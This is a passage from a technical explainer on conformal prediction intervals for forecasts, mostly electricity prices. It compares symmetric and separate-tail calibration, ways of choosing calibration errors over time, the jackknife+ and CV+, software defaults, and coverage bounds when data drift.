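| Adaptive conformal inference | 83.2% | 76.6% | 79.9% |
| Width-adaptive conformal inference | 81.1% | 80.7% | 80.9% |

Adaptive conformal inference had almost exactly the target coverage overall, but its single correction narrowed the intervals too little in the volatile state and too much in the calm one. The width-adaptive version brought coverage close to 80% in both states and had the lower Winkler score in each. The simulation suits the width-adaptive version well because the initial widths in the two states never overlap, so each width corresponds to only one state.

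The gain was smaller on Spanish day-ahead electricity prices for 2024. Sebastián and colleagues sorted the hours into 20 groups by interval width and averaged the gap between each group's coverage and the target. With their preferred initial model and 90% intervals, the average gap was 3.6 percentage points without correction, 3.3 with adaptive conformal inference and 2.6 with the width-adaptive version. Each figure had a standard deviation of about one point, so the evidence for an improvement is modest. The two corrected methods had almost the same Winkler score, 59.4.

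The method's miss rate is guaranteed to approach the target in the long run for every range of interval widths that occurs infinitely often. The proof assumes that the working rates stay within fixed limits, which Sebastián and colleagues consider plausible but do not prove. It covers weights that shrink by a constant factor from one width range to the next, but the experiments used the exponential formula above. The researchers report similar results with both. Unlike Mondrian calibration, the method has no guarantee for a finite number of days. Equal coverage across widths is useful only if the initial intervals are wider on days that are harder to forecast.

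## Symmetric intervals when errors are skewed

Split conformal prediction ranks absolute errors, so a price 20 euros above the forecast gets the same score as a price 20 euros below it. The same threshold applies in both directions, so the interval is symmetric around the forecast even if the errors are skewed. Dividing the errors by the scale function doesn't change this, because it widens or narrows both sides by the same factor.

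The coverage guarantee still holds, but it limits only the total miss rate and not how the misses divide between the two sides.

### A forecast that never sees spikes coming

Suppose the trader's model predicts ordinary prices well but never predicts a spike. On 92% of days its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5 euros. On the other 8%, the price exceeds the forecast by 40 to 100 euros, with every value in that range equally likely.

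With a large calibration set, the 90% threshold is about 11.5 euros. The interval then misses every spike, which accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points of misses. The other two are split equally between ordinary days above and below the interval, so the price is above the interval on 9% of days and below it on 1%. A buyer who expects the price to exceed the upper end on only one day in twenty will see this happen almost twice as often.

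| 90% interval | Range around the forecast | Width | Misses below | Misses above | Average Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −11.5 to +11.5 | 23 | 1% | 9% | 117 |
| 5% in each tail | −8 to +62.5 | 70.5 | 5% | 5% | 91 |

An interval that misses 5% of outcomes on each side has to extend into the range of the spikes, so it is three times as wide as the symmetric interval. It still has the better Winkler score, because the symmetric interval misses spikes by 58 euros on average and the score adds a penalty of 20 points for each euro.

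The symmetric interval can also be wider than the interval with equal tails. If spikes occur on 12% of days instead of 8%, the symmetric interval can no longer exclude them all. Its threshold rises to 50 euros, which makes it 100 euros wide, although prices almost never fall more than 15 euros below the forecast. The interval with equal tails runs from about −8 to +75 euros around the forecast and is about 83 euros wide.

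### Ranking the two sides separately

The alternative keeps the sign of each error and gives each tail half of the miss rate:

1. Record the signed error y − ŷ for every observation in the calibration set.
2. Sort the errors. The lower offset is the one at rank ⌊(n + 1)α/2⌋, where these brackets mean rounding down, and the upper offset is the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/2)⌉.
3. Add both offsets to the new forecast.

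*Conformal Multi-Target Hyperrectangles* (2024) calls this method signed-conformal regression and cites a 2014 paper by Henrik Linusson and colleagues for it. The method is in effect historical simulation with the n + 1 correction.

The trader's 19 errors run from −14 to 30, and the ranks are 1 and 19, so a forecast of 85 euros gives an interval from 71 to 115. That interval is 44 euros wide, while the symmetric interval, from 65 to 105, is 40 euros wide.

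Applying the earlier rank argument to each offset limits the miss rate to α/2 on each side, and therefore to α in total. Rounding now happens at both ends, so total coverage can exceed the target by up to 2/(n + 1), compared with 1/(n + 1) for the symmetric interval (Das, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2026, *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*).

Like total coverage, tail coverage is an average over calibration sets and over all conditions. With 99 calibration errors, the upper-tail miss rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points around its 5% target, so a single set can easily give 3% or 7%.

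Both offsets must exist for the interval to be finite, which roughly doubles the data requirement:

| Target coverage | Fewest errors, symmetric | Fewest errors, 5%, 2.5% or 0.5% per tail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 199 |

Splitting α unequally between the tails does not lower these minimums. Wang (2026), in *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals*, shows that however α is split, both ends of the interval can be finite only if α is at least 2/(n + 1).

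### Width and the division of misses

Cuonzo and Deliu (2026) measured the trade-off in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*. They simulated 500 series of 3,000 observations for each of several error distributions and predicted each value from the one before. The target was 90% coverage, with 5% of outcomes falling below the interval and 5% above it. In the table, "lower coverage" is the share of outcomes above the lower end of the interval, and "upper coverage" is the share below the upper end, so the target for each is 95%.

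| Errors | Method | Lower coverage | Upper coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Symmetric | 95.2% | 95.2% | 3.34 |
| Normal | Separate tails | 95.2% | 95.2% | 3.35 |
| Heavy-tailed, symmetric | Symmetric | 95.2% | 95.1% | 4.12 |
| Heavy-tailed, symmetric | Separate tails | 95.2% | 95.2% | 4.15 |
| Heavy-tailed, skewed downwards | Symmetric | 90.5% | 100% | 2.29 |
| Heavy-tailed, skewed downwards | Separate tails | 95.2% | 95.9% | 2.63 |

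When errors were skewed, every miss of the symmetric interval was on the lower side, and calibrating each tail separately to correct this widened the intervals by 15%. When errors were symmetric, separate calibration widened them by less than 1%. Normalising did not correct the imbalance. When the intervals were based on errors divided by their predicted standard deviation, 91% of outcomes were above the lower limit and 100% were below the upper limit.

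Cuonzo and Deliu attribute the extra width partly to a looser guarantee, since their upper bound allows a 90% interval to have up to about 95% coverage however large the calibration set is. For signed errors from a single forecast, this bound seems too pessimistic. A price cannot be both above and below the same interval, so the two miss rates add up, and the bound from Das and colleagues applies. The skewed intervals are wider because they reach further into the long tail.

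Wang explains why splitting misses equally between the two tails can make an interval longer than necessary. Suppose the upper tail is so heavy that the error exceeded with a small probability s grows like s^(−ξ) as s shrinks, where ξ (xi) measures the heaviness of the tail, and the lower tail is much lighter. For very small miss rates, the shortest interval puts almost all misses in the upper tail, and the interval with equal tails is 2^ξ times as long, or twice as long when ξ = 1. If both tails are equally heavy and on the same scale, the equal split gives the shortest interval.

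A forecaster can therefore choose how to divide the misses between the two sides to reduce width, provided that the choice doesn't depend on the calibration errors. This only makes sense if misses on both sides are about equally harmful. A grid operator, for whom too little reserve is worse than too much, might allow 1% of peaks above the interval and 9% below, which requires at least 99 calibration errors. A single division may also suit some conditions badly. If prices spike on winter evenings and crash on sunny afternoons, using the same division for both leaves at least one group with an interval about 2^ξ times as wide as necessary.

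Cuonzo and Deliu test prediction intervals on financial returns, where the two sides clearly differ in importance because investors care more about losses than about unexpected gains. They forecast the daily returns of three exchange-traded funds: one tracking the S&P 500 from 2018 to 2025, and a leveraged technology fund and an energy fund from 2019 to 2021. They took the point forecasts and volatilities from GARCH, a standard model that predicts the variance of the next return from recent errors and variances. Because returns are not exchangeable, the paper applies a form of adaptive conformal inference to each tail separately, so that a large loss widens only the lower side. With a target of 10% in the lower tail, both the GARCH model alone and the ordinary two-sided conformal intervals missed too many losses on all three funds. The tail-specific intervals came closest to the target.

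### When symmetry is the better choice

A symmetric interval needs half as much calibration data as one with separate tails, and its threshold is less sensitive to outliers. If the trader's worst error had been 90 euros instead of 30, the separate-tail interval would have widened from 44 to 104 euros, while the symmetric one would have stayed 40 euros wide. These advantages matter most when the forecaster calibrates many groups separately. A group of 36 errors is enough for a symmetric 95% interval but not for one with separate tails. At 90%, the separate-tail interval covers the full range of the 36 errors.

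Calibrating both sides of the interval together, using absolute errors, also makes sense when errors are nearly symmetric. Uniejewski and Ziel recommend it when there is no strong evidence of directional bias. In their German solar forecasts, the accuracy score for the whole predicted distribution (lower is better) was 0.1331 with absolute errors and 0.1329 with signed errors.

A simple check for skew is to look at the signs of the largest errors. If errors are symmetric around zero, each of the ten largest is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance that nine or more have the same sign is about 2%. This check, like any that guides the choice of score, should use out-of-fold errors.

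### Biased forecasts and quantities that cannot be negative

Forecast bias is another reason to keep the signs of the errors. If every forecast is too low by b, each absolute error changes by at most |b|, so the symmetric interval can grow by up to 2|b|. If the tails are handled separately, as in historical simulation, the interval shifts but keeps its width. The trader's coding mistake, which widened the symmetric interval by 100 euros, would have left the separate-tail interval at 44 euros.

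Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024) prove both results in *Bias-Aware Conformal Prediction for Metric-Based Imaging Pipelines* and test them on CT scans for radiotherapy. Reconstructing scans from few X-ray images caused systematic errors in organ volumes. Across 100 random splits, each with 35 patients for calibration and five for testing, separate tails gave shorter 90% intervals for seven of eight measurements. For the volume of the right lung, where the bias was 87 cm³, the average length fell from 304 to 200 cm³. For the heart, which had almost no bias, the average length rose from 303 to 450 cm³. The rank rule uses the most extreme of 35 scores at each end, so a single unusual patient can have a large effect.

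A forecaster can correct a constant bias by estimating it from out-of-fold errors and subtracting it from the forecasts before calibrating. This keeps the symmetric method's smaller data requirement but does not help with skew.

Wind output, air pollution and volatility cannot be negative, but a symmetric interval around a low forecast often extends below zero. Cutting it off at zero leaves coverage unchanged, because no outcomes fall below zero. All misses at these low forecasts lie above the interval. If the lower end is of no interest, the forecaster can use an interval from zero to an upper limit and put the whole miss rate in the upper tail, which needs only nine calibration errors for 90% coverage. Wang's tests suggest that this loses little when the quantity is strongly skewed. On 24,944 French motor insurance claims and 72,685 American wildfires, a rule that looked for the shortest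 intervals gave the lower tail the smallest share of the miss rate that still allowed a finite lower end.

Evidence on treating the two tails separately for such quantities is mixed. In *Asymmetric and Self-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Time-Series Forecasting with Distribution Shift*, Lin and Lin keep errors above and below the forecast in separate lists and adapt the miss rate for each. For the volatility of Nvidia's stock, this reduced the share of intervals that reached below zero from 12.0% with ordinary adaptive conformal inference to 8.2%, but made the intervals 16% wider. Intervals for three other stocks were 12% to 18% wider. Lin and Lin explain that the intervals are wider because each list has fewer errors, so a large error keeps its influence for longer.

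For fine-particle pollution in Beijing, separate lists reduced the average interval width from 319 to 205, with coverage nearly unchanged at about 89%. The forecasting model was trained with a loss that penalised forecasts below the outcome 1.5 times as heavily as forecasts above it. This loss biases the forecasts, and symmetric intervals do badly when forecasts are biased.

### Separate sides for solar and wind

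Gangwar and colleagues combine separate tails with normalised scores. They divide each error by the ensemble spread, as described earlier, and then compute one score for outcomes above the forecast and one for outcomes below it:

E⁺ = max(y − ŷ, 0) / σ̂ and E⁻ = max(ŷ − y, 0) / σ̂.

An outcome above the forecast has E⁻ = 0, and one below it has E⁺ = 0. For a 95% interval, each score gets its own threshold at the 97.5% level, so the upper and lower half-widths can differ while both still grow with the spread.

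They tested the method on hourly data from 2020 to 2025 for Phoenix, De Bilt, Cape Town and Seville. To find out what each component contributes, they added them one after another. The average Winkler scores were:

| Target | Hours ahead | Symmetric, constant width | Normalised, separate sides | Plus floor, groups and scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1 | 232.7 | 164.9 | 164.9 |
| Solar | 6 | 460.1 | 373.5 | 380.7 |
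| Solar | 12 | 506.1 | 441.0 | 452.7 |
| Wind | 1 | 2.84 | 2.67 | 2.54 |
| Wind | 6 | 8.40 | 9.29 | 8.33 |
| Wind | 12 | 10.56 | 11.89 | 10.69 |

Normalising with separate sides improved the solar score by 13% to 29%, but worsened the wind score by 11% at six hours and 13% at twelve. The experiment introduced normalisation and separate sides in the same step, so it does not isolate the effect of either. Normalisation seems to have caused the worse wind scores at longer horizons, because calibrating wind separately for low, medium and high ensemble spread (last column), which can correct the scale function, brings the scores back to about those of the symmetric method. If so, separate sides may have had little effect on the wind scores.

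Their tables give total coverage, which was at least 95% for every version, but not how often outcomes fell above or below the interval. The method also switches to common thresholds only when a group has fewer than 30 errors, whereas a 95% interval with separate tails needs at least 39 errors. With years of hourly data, few groups should be that small.

*Skew-adaptive conformal prediction* lets the asymmetry vary with the inputs, so an interval could extend mostly above the point forecast on a winter evening and mostly below it on a sunny afternoon.

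### Predicting the two ends directly

Conformalised quantile regression, Romano and colleagues' alternative to the normalised method, trains a model to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles of the price for given inputs, instead of centring the interval on a point forecast. The training loss for the 95% quantile is 0.95 times the absolute error when the price is above the prediction and 0.05 times the absolute error when it is below, so the average loss is lowest when 5% of prices are above the prediction. The loss for the 5% quantile swaps these weights.

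These predicted ends have no coverage guarantee, so the method calibrates them on held-out data. For an observed price y and predicted ends q_lo and q_hi, the score is the larger of q_lo − y and y − q_hi. If the ends are 74 and 112 euros, a price of 120 scores 8, and a price of 90 scores −16 because it is 16 euros inside the nearer end. The rank rule then sets the threshold, which is subtracted from the lower end and added to the upper end. A threshold of 3 gives 71 to 115. A negative threshold narrows the interval, which corrects quantile models whose intervals are too wide.

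In Romano and colleagues' comparison on 11 data sets, uncalibrated neural networks had 88.5% coverage and an average width of 1.49. Calibration changed these to 90.1% and 1.40. Uncalibrated forests gave intervals that were too wide, with 92.6% coverage and a width of 2.23. Calibrated forests had 90.3% coverage and a width of 1.41, partly because Romano and colleagues also tuned the quantile levels.

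Even if the interval is lopsided before calibration, calibration guarantees only its total coverage, because the same threshold adjusts both ends. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) calibrates quantile models separately for each group of people, and warns that when scores are highly skewed, most misses can fall on one side. The remedy is again to rank the scores for the two ends separately.

That remedy widens the intervals here too. In Romano and colleagues' experiments, the average width rose from 1.40 to 1.58 for neural networks and from 1.41 to 1.57 for forests. *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (2026) compared the two kinds of calibration for quantile regression and a related method. Calibrating the ends separately gave longer intervals in 69% of cases on average, excluding one data set, and did not improve coverage in the worst-covered regions on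 either side. Separate calibration has less to correct once the model has captured the skew.

Cuonzo and Deliu compared the signed score with a version that replaces negative scores with zero, so that calibration can widen an end of the interval but never pull it in. On the skewed data, that version had 100% upper coverage and an average width of 3.36, compared with 96.9% and 2.74 for the signed score.

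Quantile regression requires a model trained to predict quantiles, and the 95% quantile is hard to learn when spikes are rare. A forecaster who only has someone else's point forecast can use it as the model's input. Uniejewski and Ziel fitted each quantile of German electricity demand as a linear function of the official demand forecast, without conformal calibration. The accuracy score was 0.61, compared with 0.77 for symmetric conformal intervals (lower is better).

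## Choosing the errors used for calibration

Absolute, signed and normalised scores all need held-out errors, and a price history can supply these in several ways. Take Kath and Ziel's window, the latest 330 days, with 247 days for fitting and 83 for calibration. If the trader is forecasting the price for 1 December, the window starts on 5 January. Forecasters mainly use four designs:

- A random split draws the 247 fitting days at random from the whole window.
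- A fixed chronological split fits the model on the oldest 247 days, computes the threshold from the newest 83, and keeps both for later forecasts.
- A rolling sequential split does the same, but moves the window forward and refits the model every day.
- Forecasting from successive origins means refitting the model before each calibration day, on the 247 days just before it, and recording its error one day ahead.

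| Design | Days behind the forecast for 1 December | Gap between the last fitted day and each calibration day | Gap between the last fitted day and 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 247 scattered over the window | None: fitted days lie on both sides | Usually 1 day |
| Fixed chronological | 5 January to 8 September | 1 to 83 days | 84 days, and growing |
| Rolling sequential | 5 January to 8 September | 1 to 83 days | 84 days |
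| Successive origins | 29 March to 30 November | 1 day | 1 day |

Calibration works best when past errors arise the same way tomorrow's will, and only the last design has the same gap in both columns.

### The case for a random split

Kath and Ziel split their data at random because electricity prices have weekly and yearly patterns. They argue that exchangeability requires the order of the days not to matter, and that shuffling ensures this. Shuffling also prevents what they call seasonal overfitting, where the model trains only on one part of the year.

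The seasonal point is sound, since both chronological splits in the example fit the model without any days from late autumn. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Two-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (2022) also defends random splitting, arguing that a sequential split can give very biased results when the trend or season differs between the two parts or when the fitting part is very small.

Shuffling past days before choosing the calibration set does not make them exchangeable with tomorrow, as the theorem requires, because the shuffle doesn't include tomorrow. A random sample of days from the past eleven months gives a threshold close to the 90th percentile of the errors over that period. If errors in December are twice as large as usual, the December intervals will be too narrow.

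Shuffling can also make the calibration errors too small. With 75% of days in the fitting part, a calibration day has fitting days on both sides 56% of the time and on at least one side 94% of the time. The model may therefore have learned that week's market conditions partly from later days, which are not available when forecasting tomorrow.

Suppose that the deviations of daily prices from their seasonal average are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next. If a flexible model estimates the price on a calibration day from the days on either side, its errors have a standard deviation 0.32 times that of the deviations. For tomorrow's price it can use only earlier days, and the ratio rises to 0.44. A 90% interval calibrated on the errors from the calibration days would therefore contain tomorrow's price only about 78% of the time.

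This is close to a worst case. Kath and Ziel's models already receive yesterday's price as an input, and a linear model with few coefficients can't easily memorise particular weeks. However, using past prices creates another leak, because the price on a calibration day can also be an input for the next day, which may be in the fitting part.

Zaffran and colleagues compared random and sequential splits on simulated series whose noise was correlated over time. They forecast the series with random forests and updated the split at each step. Random splits gave significantly narrower intervals than sequential ones and slightly lower coverage. The intervals were probably narrower because a forest fitted on days from the whole window learns the average level of the noise in that window, which the calibration days share and the next day may not. The forest could not have narrowed them by filling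 in a day from its neighbours, because the inputs were unrelated to time.

The comparison does not show which split is better overall, because it reports coverage and width separately. Kath and Ziel's own tests do not show this either, since they compare random held-out errors with in-sample errors. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) calls random splitting inappropriate for time series, and *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) treats it only as a diagnostic, not as a test of how a method would perform in use. Random splitting seems acceptable for a small model whose errors are nearly uncorrelated. If the model is flexible or its errors are persistent, the calibration days should come after the fitting days.

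### Why a chronological split often works

A chronological split does not guarantee coverage for dependent data, but coverage is often close to the target. Barber and Pananjady (2025) explain why in *Predictive inference for time series*. In their simplest simulation, the forecaster knows the true regression function, and each error is the sum of the latest t + 1 independent shocks, so errors more than t steps apart are independent. The loss of coverage was roughly proportional to t/n, where n is the number of calibration errors, so doubling n roughly halves the loss.

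Most of the calibration errors are too old to be related to tomorrow's error. The last few are related to it, but they have little influence on a threshold computed from hundreds of errors. Barber and Pananjady prove bounds of this kind for a broad class of series whose distribution is stable over time.

The first few calibration errors may be unusually small, because the model was trained on the days just before the calibration period. If the model uses the prices of the previous L days, the proof leaves out the first L scores of that period. For a model that uses the price from a week earlier, it would leave out the first seven.

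These results do not help when the dependence lasts about as long as the calibration set. Zaffran and colleagues simulated errors with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring steps, so the correlation takes 69 steps to fall by half. With the latest 500 errors as the calibration set, a 90% interval covered 72.6% of the next 500 values.

### Refreshing the split every day

With a fixed split, both the model and the threshold become outdated. Zaffran and colleagues call the rolling version online sequential split conformal prediction (OSSCP). In their simulations, it had much better coverage than a fixed split, and the advantage grew as the errors became more correlated. Its coverage reached 90% when the coefficients controlling the correlation were below 0.9, but not when they were higher.

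One study of French electricity prices used a three-year window for each hour of the day, with the first 18 months for fitting and the latest 18 months for calibration. The model is refitted daily, but the latest day in its fitting data is always 18 months old. If the market has changed since then, the forecasts are poor both for the calibration days and for tomorrow, and the intervals are wide.

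Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, correct this with a version they call OSSCP-horizon, which takes its errors from successive origins:

1. For each calibration day, fit the model on a window that ends the day before.
2. Record the score of that model on the calibration day.
3. Fit the model on the window that ends today, and forecast tomorrow.
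4. Compute the threshold from the recorded scores and put the interval around the forecast.

If the forecast is for h days ahead, the fitting window ends h days before each calibration day.

One study tested plain OSSCP and OSSCP-horizon on French prices for 2020 and 2021, with models that predict quantiles. Plain OSSCP did not reach its target coverage. For quantile random forests after September 2021, when prices rose sharply, it did worse than no calibration. OSSCP-horizon reached the target before September 2021 with shorter intervals. Afterwards it came much closer to the target than plain OSSCP, though it still fell short with the linear model.

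On the first day, this method requires one fit per calibration day. After that, it needs one new fit a day if the trader stores the scores. In effect, the trader keeps a log of the model's real forecasts and their errors, so the method also suits forecasts from an outside supplier whose model the trader cannot refit.

If the model is refitted every day, each score comes from a different model, so the coverage theorem does not apply even if the days are exchangeable. If the fitted model changes little from day to day, this should matter less than using a model that is months out of date.

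### Data for fitting and data for calibration

In a split, each day used for calibration is a day less for fitting. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, put the trade-off into a formula. They compare the constant-width interval with an ideal one, which uses the true median as its forecast and the true 90th percentile of the absolute errors around it as its half-width. The difference in width is at most

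2 × (largest error of the fitted median) + 2 × (error of the threshold),

where the second term refers to a threshold computed from errors around the true median. If the fitted median is never more than 3 euros off and that threshold is 2 euros off, the width is within 10 euros of the ideal.

More fitting data reduces the first term, and more calibration data reduces the second. If the dependence fades quickly, the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of calibration errors, so halving it takes four times as many errors. With long memory, where correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite, the second term can shrink much more slowly.

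For small models, it may be better to use more than the 25% of the data that Kath and Ziel set aside for calibration. By the textbook formula, a linear regression with 16 coefficients, as many as in their equation for German prices, has errors only about 1.5% larger when fitted on 165 days instead of 247. This increases the calibration set from 83 to 165 errors, which lowers the standard deviation of realised coverage from 3.2 to 2.3 percentage points if the errors are independent. A neural network would lose much more accuracy from the smaller fitting set.

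Kath and Ziel chose their 75% after limited tuning and advise trying splits from 10/90 to 90/10 in steps of ten percentage points. This search must use data from before the final calibration period so that the design does not depend on the calibration errors. Dutot and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 25% for calibration when the data are independent. They tried 25%, 50% and 75% and present results mainly for 50%, as a compromise between responding quickly to changes and having a large enough calibration set.

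### Long and short windows

A long calibration window gives a stable threshold, but a short one reflects current conditions sooner. Suppose that the trader's errors are normal and their standard deviation doubles overnight. Thirty days later, the intervals depend on how much of the window comes from before the change:

| Calibration errors | Standard deviation of realised coverage in a steady market | Coverage 30 days after errors double |
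|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.2 points | 90% |
| 60 | 3.8 points | 81% |
| 180 | 2.2 points | 67% |
| 364 | 1.6 points | 63% |

The 30-day window has fully adjusted, but its coverage is erratic even when nothing changes, and it cannot give a finite 99% interval. The 364-day window takes a year to adjust, and when the market calms down again, it keeps the intervals too wide for another year.

Adding older data to a calibration set can reduce coverage. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* reports a test on hourly bike rentals that used a chronological split and a different calibration method. When the calibration set grew from the latest 300 demand cycles to the latest 1,000, coverage fell from 87% to 81% with linear quantile regression and from 88% to 81% with gradient boosting, presumably because the older cycles were less like the test period.

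Dependence also makes the coverage figures in the middle column of the table too optimistic. If volatile days come in clusters, a window of 60 days may contain one cluster or none. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive how realised coverage varies under dependence and show that its distribution need not approach a normal curve when dependence is very strong.

When the errors come from successive forecast origins, a forecaster can choose the lengths of the fitting and calibration windows independently. A trader could fit the model on three years of data to capture seasonal patterns and still compute the threshold from the latest 90 errors. In a sequential split, however, a longer calibration period pushes the fitting data further into the past.

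A forecaster can also combine intervals from calibration windows of different lengths. Dutot and colleagues used windows from 90 days to about four years and weighted the resulting intervals according to recent performance. The next section describes another option, weighting or selecting the past errors themselves.

### Separate thresholds by hour and horizon

Kath and Ziel, like Zaffran and colleagues, fit and calibrate each hour of the day separately, so each threshold has a much smaller calibration set. A window of 330 days has 7,920 hourly prices. Using a quarter of them for calibration would give 1,980 errors but only 82 or 83 for each hour, which is too few for a 99% interval.

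The true loss is smaller than 24 to 1 because prices on the same day move together, so 1,980 errors from 83 days hold far less information than 1,980 independent ones. If the hourly thresholds are too unstable, the trader can group similar hours into a few blocks, or use a scale function that takes the hour as an input and compute one threshold for all hours.

Forecasts for several steps ahead raise the same issue, because errors usually grow with the forecast horizon. In *conformalForecast*, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) calibrated the Australian market operator's price forecasts for New South Wales separately at each horizon. With split conformal prediction and separate tails, the 90% intervals had an average width of 38 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour for the next 15 minutes and 68 for the quarter-hour ending an hour ahead. Coverage was close to 91% at both horizons. A single threshold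 for all horizons would have made the intervals too wide at the first horizon and too narrow at the last.

Longer horizons also have less calibration data. The error of a seven-day forecast is known only after seven days, so 100 daily forecasts up to today give 99 errors at the one-day horizon but 93 at the seven-day horizon. Seven-day forecasts issued on consecutive days also share six days of unforeseen events, so their errors are correlated even if the model is perfect.

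In a day-ahead auction, a separate threshold for each hour of the day is also a threshold for each forecast horizon. The auction sets all 24 prices for the next day at once, so the 6 p.m. price, for example, is always the same number of hours ahead.

### Cross-conformal prediction and the jackknife+

When data are scarce, a forecaster may prefer to use every day for both purposes. Unlike the ordinary jackknife, the jackknife+ of Barber and colleagues keeps each error together with the model that made it:

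1. For each past day i, fit the model on all the other days, and record its absolute error Rᵢ on day i.
2. Use the same model to forecast tomorrow, and call this forecast ŷ₋ᵢ.
3. Compute ŷ₋ᵢ − Rᵢ and ŷ₋ᵢ + Rᵢ for every day.
4. The lower end of the interval is the first set's value at rank ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, and the upper end is the second set's value at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

If a day's error is 12 euros and its model forecasts 84 euros for tomorrow, that day contributes a lower value of 72 and an upper value of 96. With the trader's 19 errors, the interval runs from the 2nd smallest lower value to the 18th smallest upper value. If all 19 models forecast 85 euros, the interval is 65 to 105 euros, as in the split method.

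When the models disagree, the guarantee is weaker. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives it as coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 80% for a nominal 90% interval. This guarantee requires exchangeable data and an algorithm that treats all observations alike, which rules out models that give recent days more weight. In practice, coverage is usually close to 90%, and this can be proved if leaving out one observation hardly changes the forecast. The paper also describes a version for data that are not exchangeable.

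The jackknife+ fits each model once per day of data, so 24 hourly models and 330 days take 7,920 fits for each set of forecasts. CV+ leaves out a group of days at a time, so with five groups it takes 120 fits. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) gives the lower bound on CV+ coverage as 1 − 2α − √(2/n), which is 72% for a 90% interval and 330 days. According to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), CV+ coverage is typically near or above the target.

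Cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk introduced earlier, uses the same groups but tests each candidate price separately. For each group, it counts the held-out errors that are at least as large as the candidate's distance from that group's forecast. It keeps the candidate if the total count across groups is high enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the resulting set always lies inside the CV+ interval.

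For time series, these methods have the same weakness as a random split, because the models that produce the errors were trained on days both before and after the day they predict. One example is Xu and Xie's Ensemble Prediction Interval (EnbPI), which fits many models on random resamples of the data, takes each day's error from the models not trained on that day, and replaces old errors with new ones as prices arrive. In Zaffran and colleagues' simulations, EnbPI's intervals became shorter and its coverage fell as the correlation between errors grew, although it worked well when the correlation lasted only one step.

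Forecasting from successive origins also reuses the data, but in time order. Each day is used first to test the model and then to fit it. Only the days before the first forecast yield no error.

### What current software does

The `cvforecast()` function in the R package conformalForecast calls the user's forecasting function at successive origins and stores the errors by horizon. By default the fitting window expands, so each model uses all the data up to its origin, but the user can set a fixed length instead. A separate setting, `ncal`, controls the number of errors used for calibration, and another determines whether this number stays fixed or grows.

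The package computes a threshold for each horizon. By default, it chooses the quantile by the rank rule, with the n + 1 correction. Users can select interpolating quantiles instead, but Wang and Girolimetto warn that these do not automatically have the exact guarantee, and that refitting the model can break exchangeability. An `update()` function adds new prices without recomputing old forecasts or changing intervals that the user has already issued.

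In StatsForecast, a Python package from Nixtla, the user sets the horizon h and the number of cross-validation windows, `n_windows`. The package refits the model for each window, forecasts the next h steps and calibrates on the errors. The series must be longer than h × `n_windows`.

Nixtla's tutorial recommends at least two windows for reliable calibration and adds that more windows improve it but take longer. Two windows are far too few for a 90% interval at each horizon, because they supply only two errors per step ahead, and a new error exceeds both one time in three. A 90% interval needs nine windows and a 99% interval needs 99. With hourly data and a 24-hour horizon, those windows take nine and 99 days of prices, in addition to the data for the first fit. The tutorial also lists theoretical coverage guarantees among the method's advantages but omits that they require exchangeable errors.

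## When the error variance changes over time

The trader's errors may be larger at 6 p.m. than at 3 a.m., larger in winter than in May, and larger when strong wind is forecast. The trader knows the hour, the date and the wind forecast before issuing the interval, so a scale function can take them as inputs and learn these patterns from past errors. As long as the patterns hold, the threshold stays correct even though the error variance changes.

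A jump between regimes is harder to handle. If a pipeline closes or the market rules change, errors may grow at every hour while the date and the wind forecast look the same. The scale function has no input that indicates the change, and if it was trained on a calm year, it has seen no examples of errors that large.

### A jump from 1 to 3

Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the scale function has learned this, so the 90% interval is ±1.645. Overnight the standard deviation rises to 3. The correct half-width is now 4.93, and coverage depends on how much of the rise the scale function has followed:

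| Predicted size | Half-width | Coverage after the jump | Average Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 42% | 25.3 |
| 2 | 3.29 | 73% | 14.9 |
| 3 | 4.93 | 90% | 12.4 |

If the intervals stay the same width, the trader should expect 17 or 18 misses in the first 30 days instead of three. When the market calms down again, an interval with a half-width of 4.93 contains practically every outcome and is three times as wide as necessary.

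A scale function can respond if its inputs include recent errors. The average absolute error over the past seven days, for example, roughly doubles within three or four days of this jump, which would bring coverage to 73%. But the model can learn what a rise in this input means only if the training data contain earlier jumps. A random forest also cannot predict an error size above the largest it was trained on, because it averages training values. Recent errors are noisy too. With normal errors, the standard deviation of a seven-day average is about 29% of its mean even when the error variance is constant.

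### A limit on the coverage lost

In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, Barber and colleagues work out how much coverage such a change can cost. Take the n calibration scores followed by the new score, and let dᵢ measure how much the distribution of this whole sequence changes if the i-th calibration score and the new score swap places. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

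coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

If the scores are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee returns. The formula requires no assumption about how the data arise.

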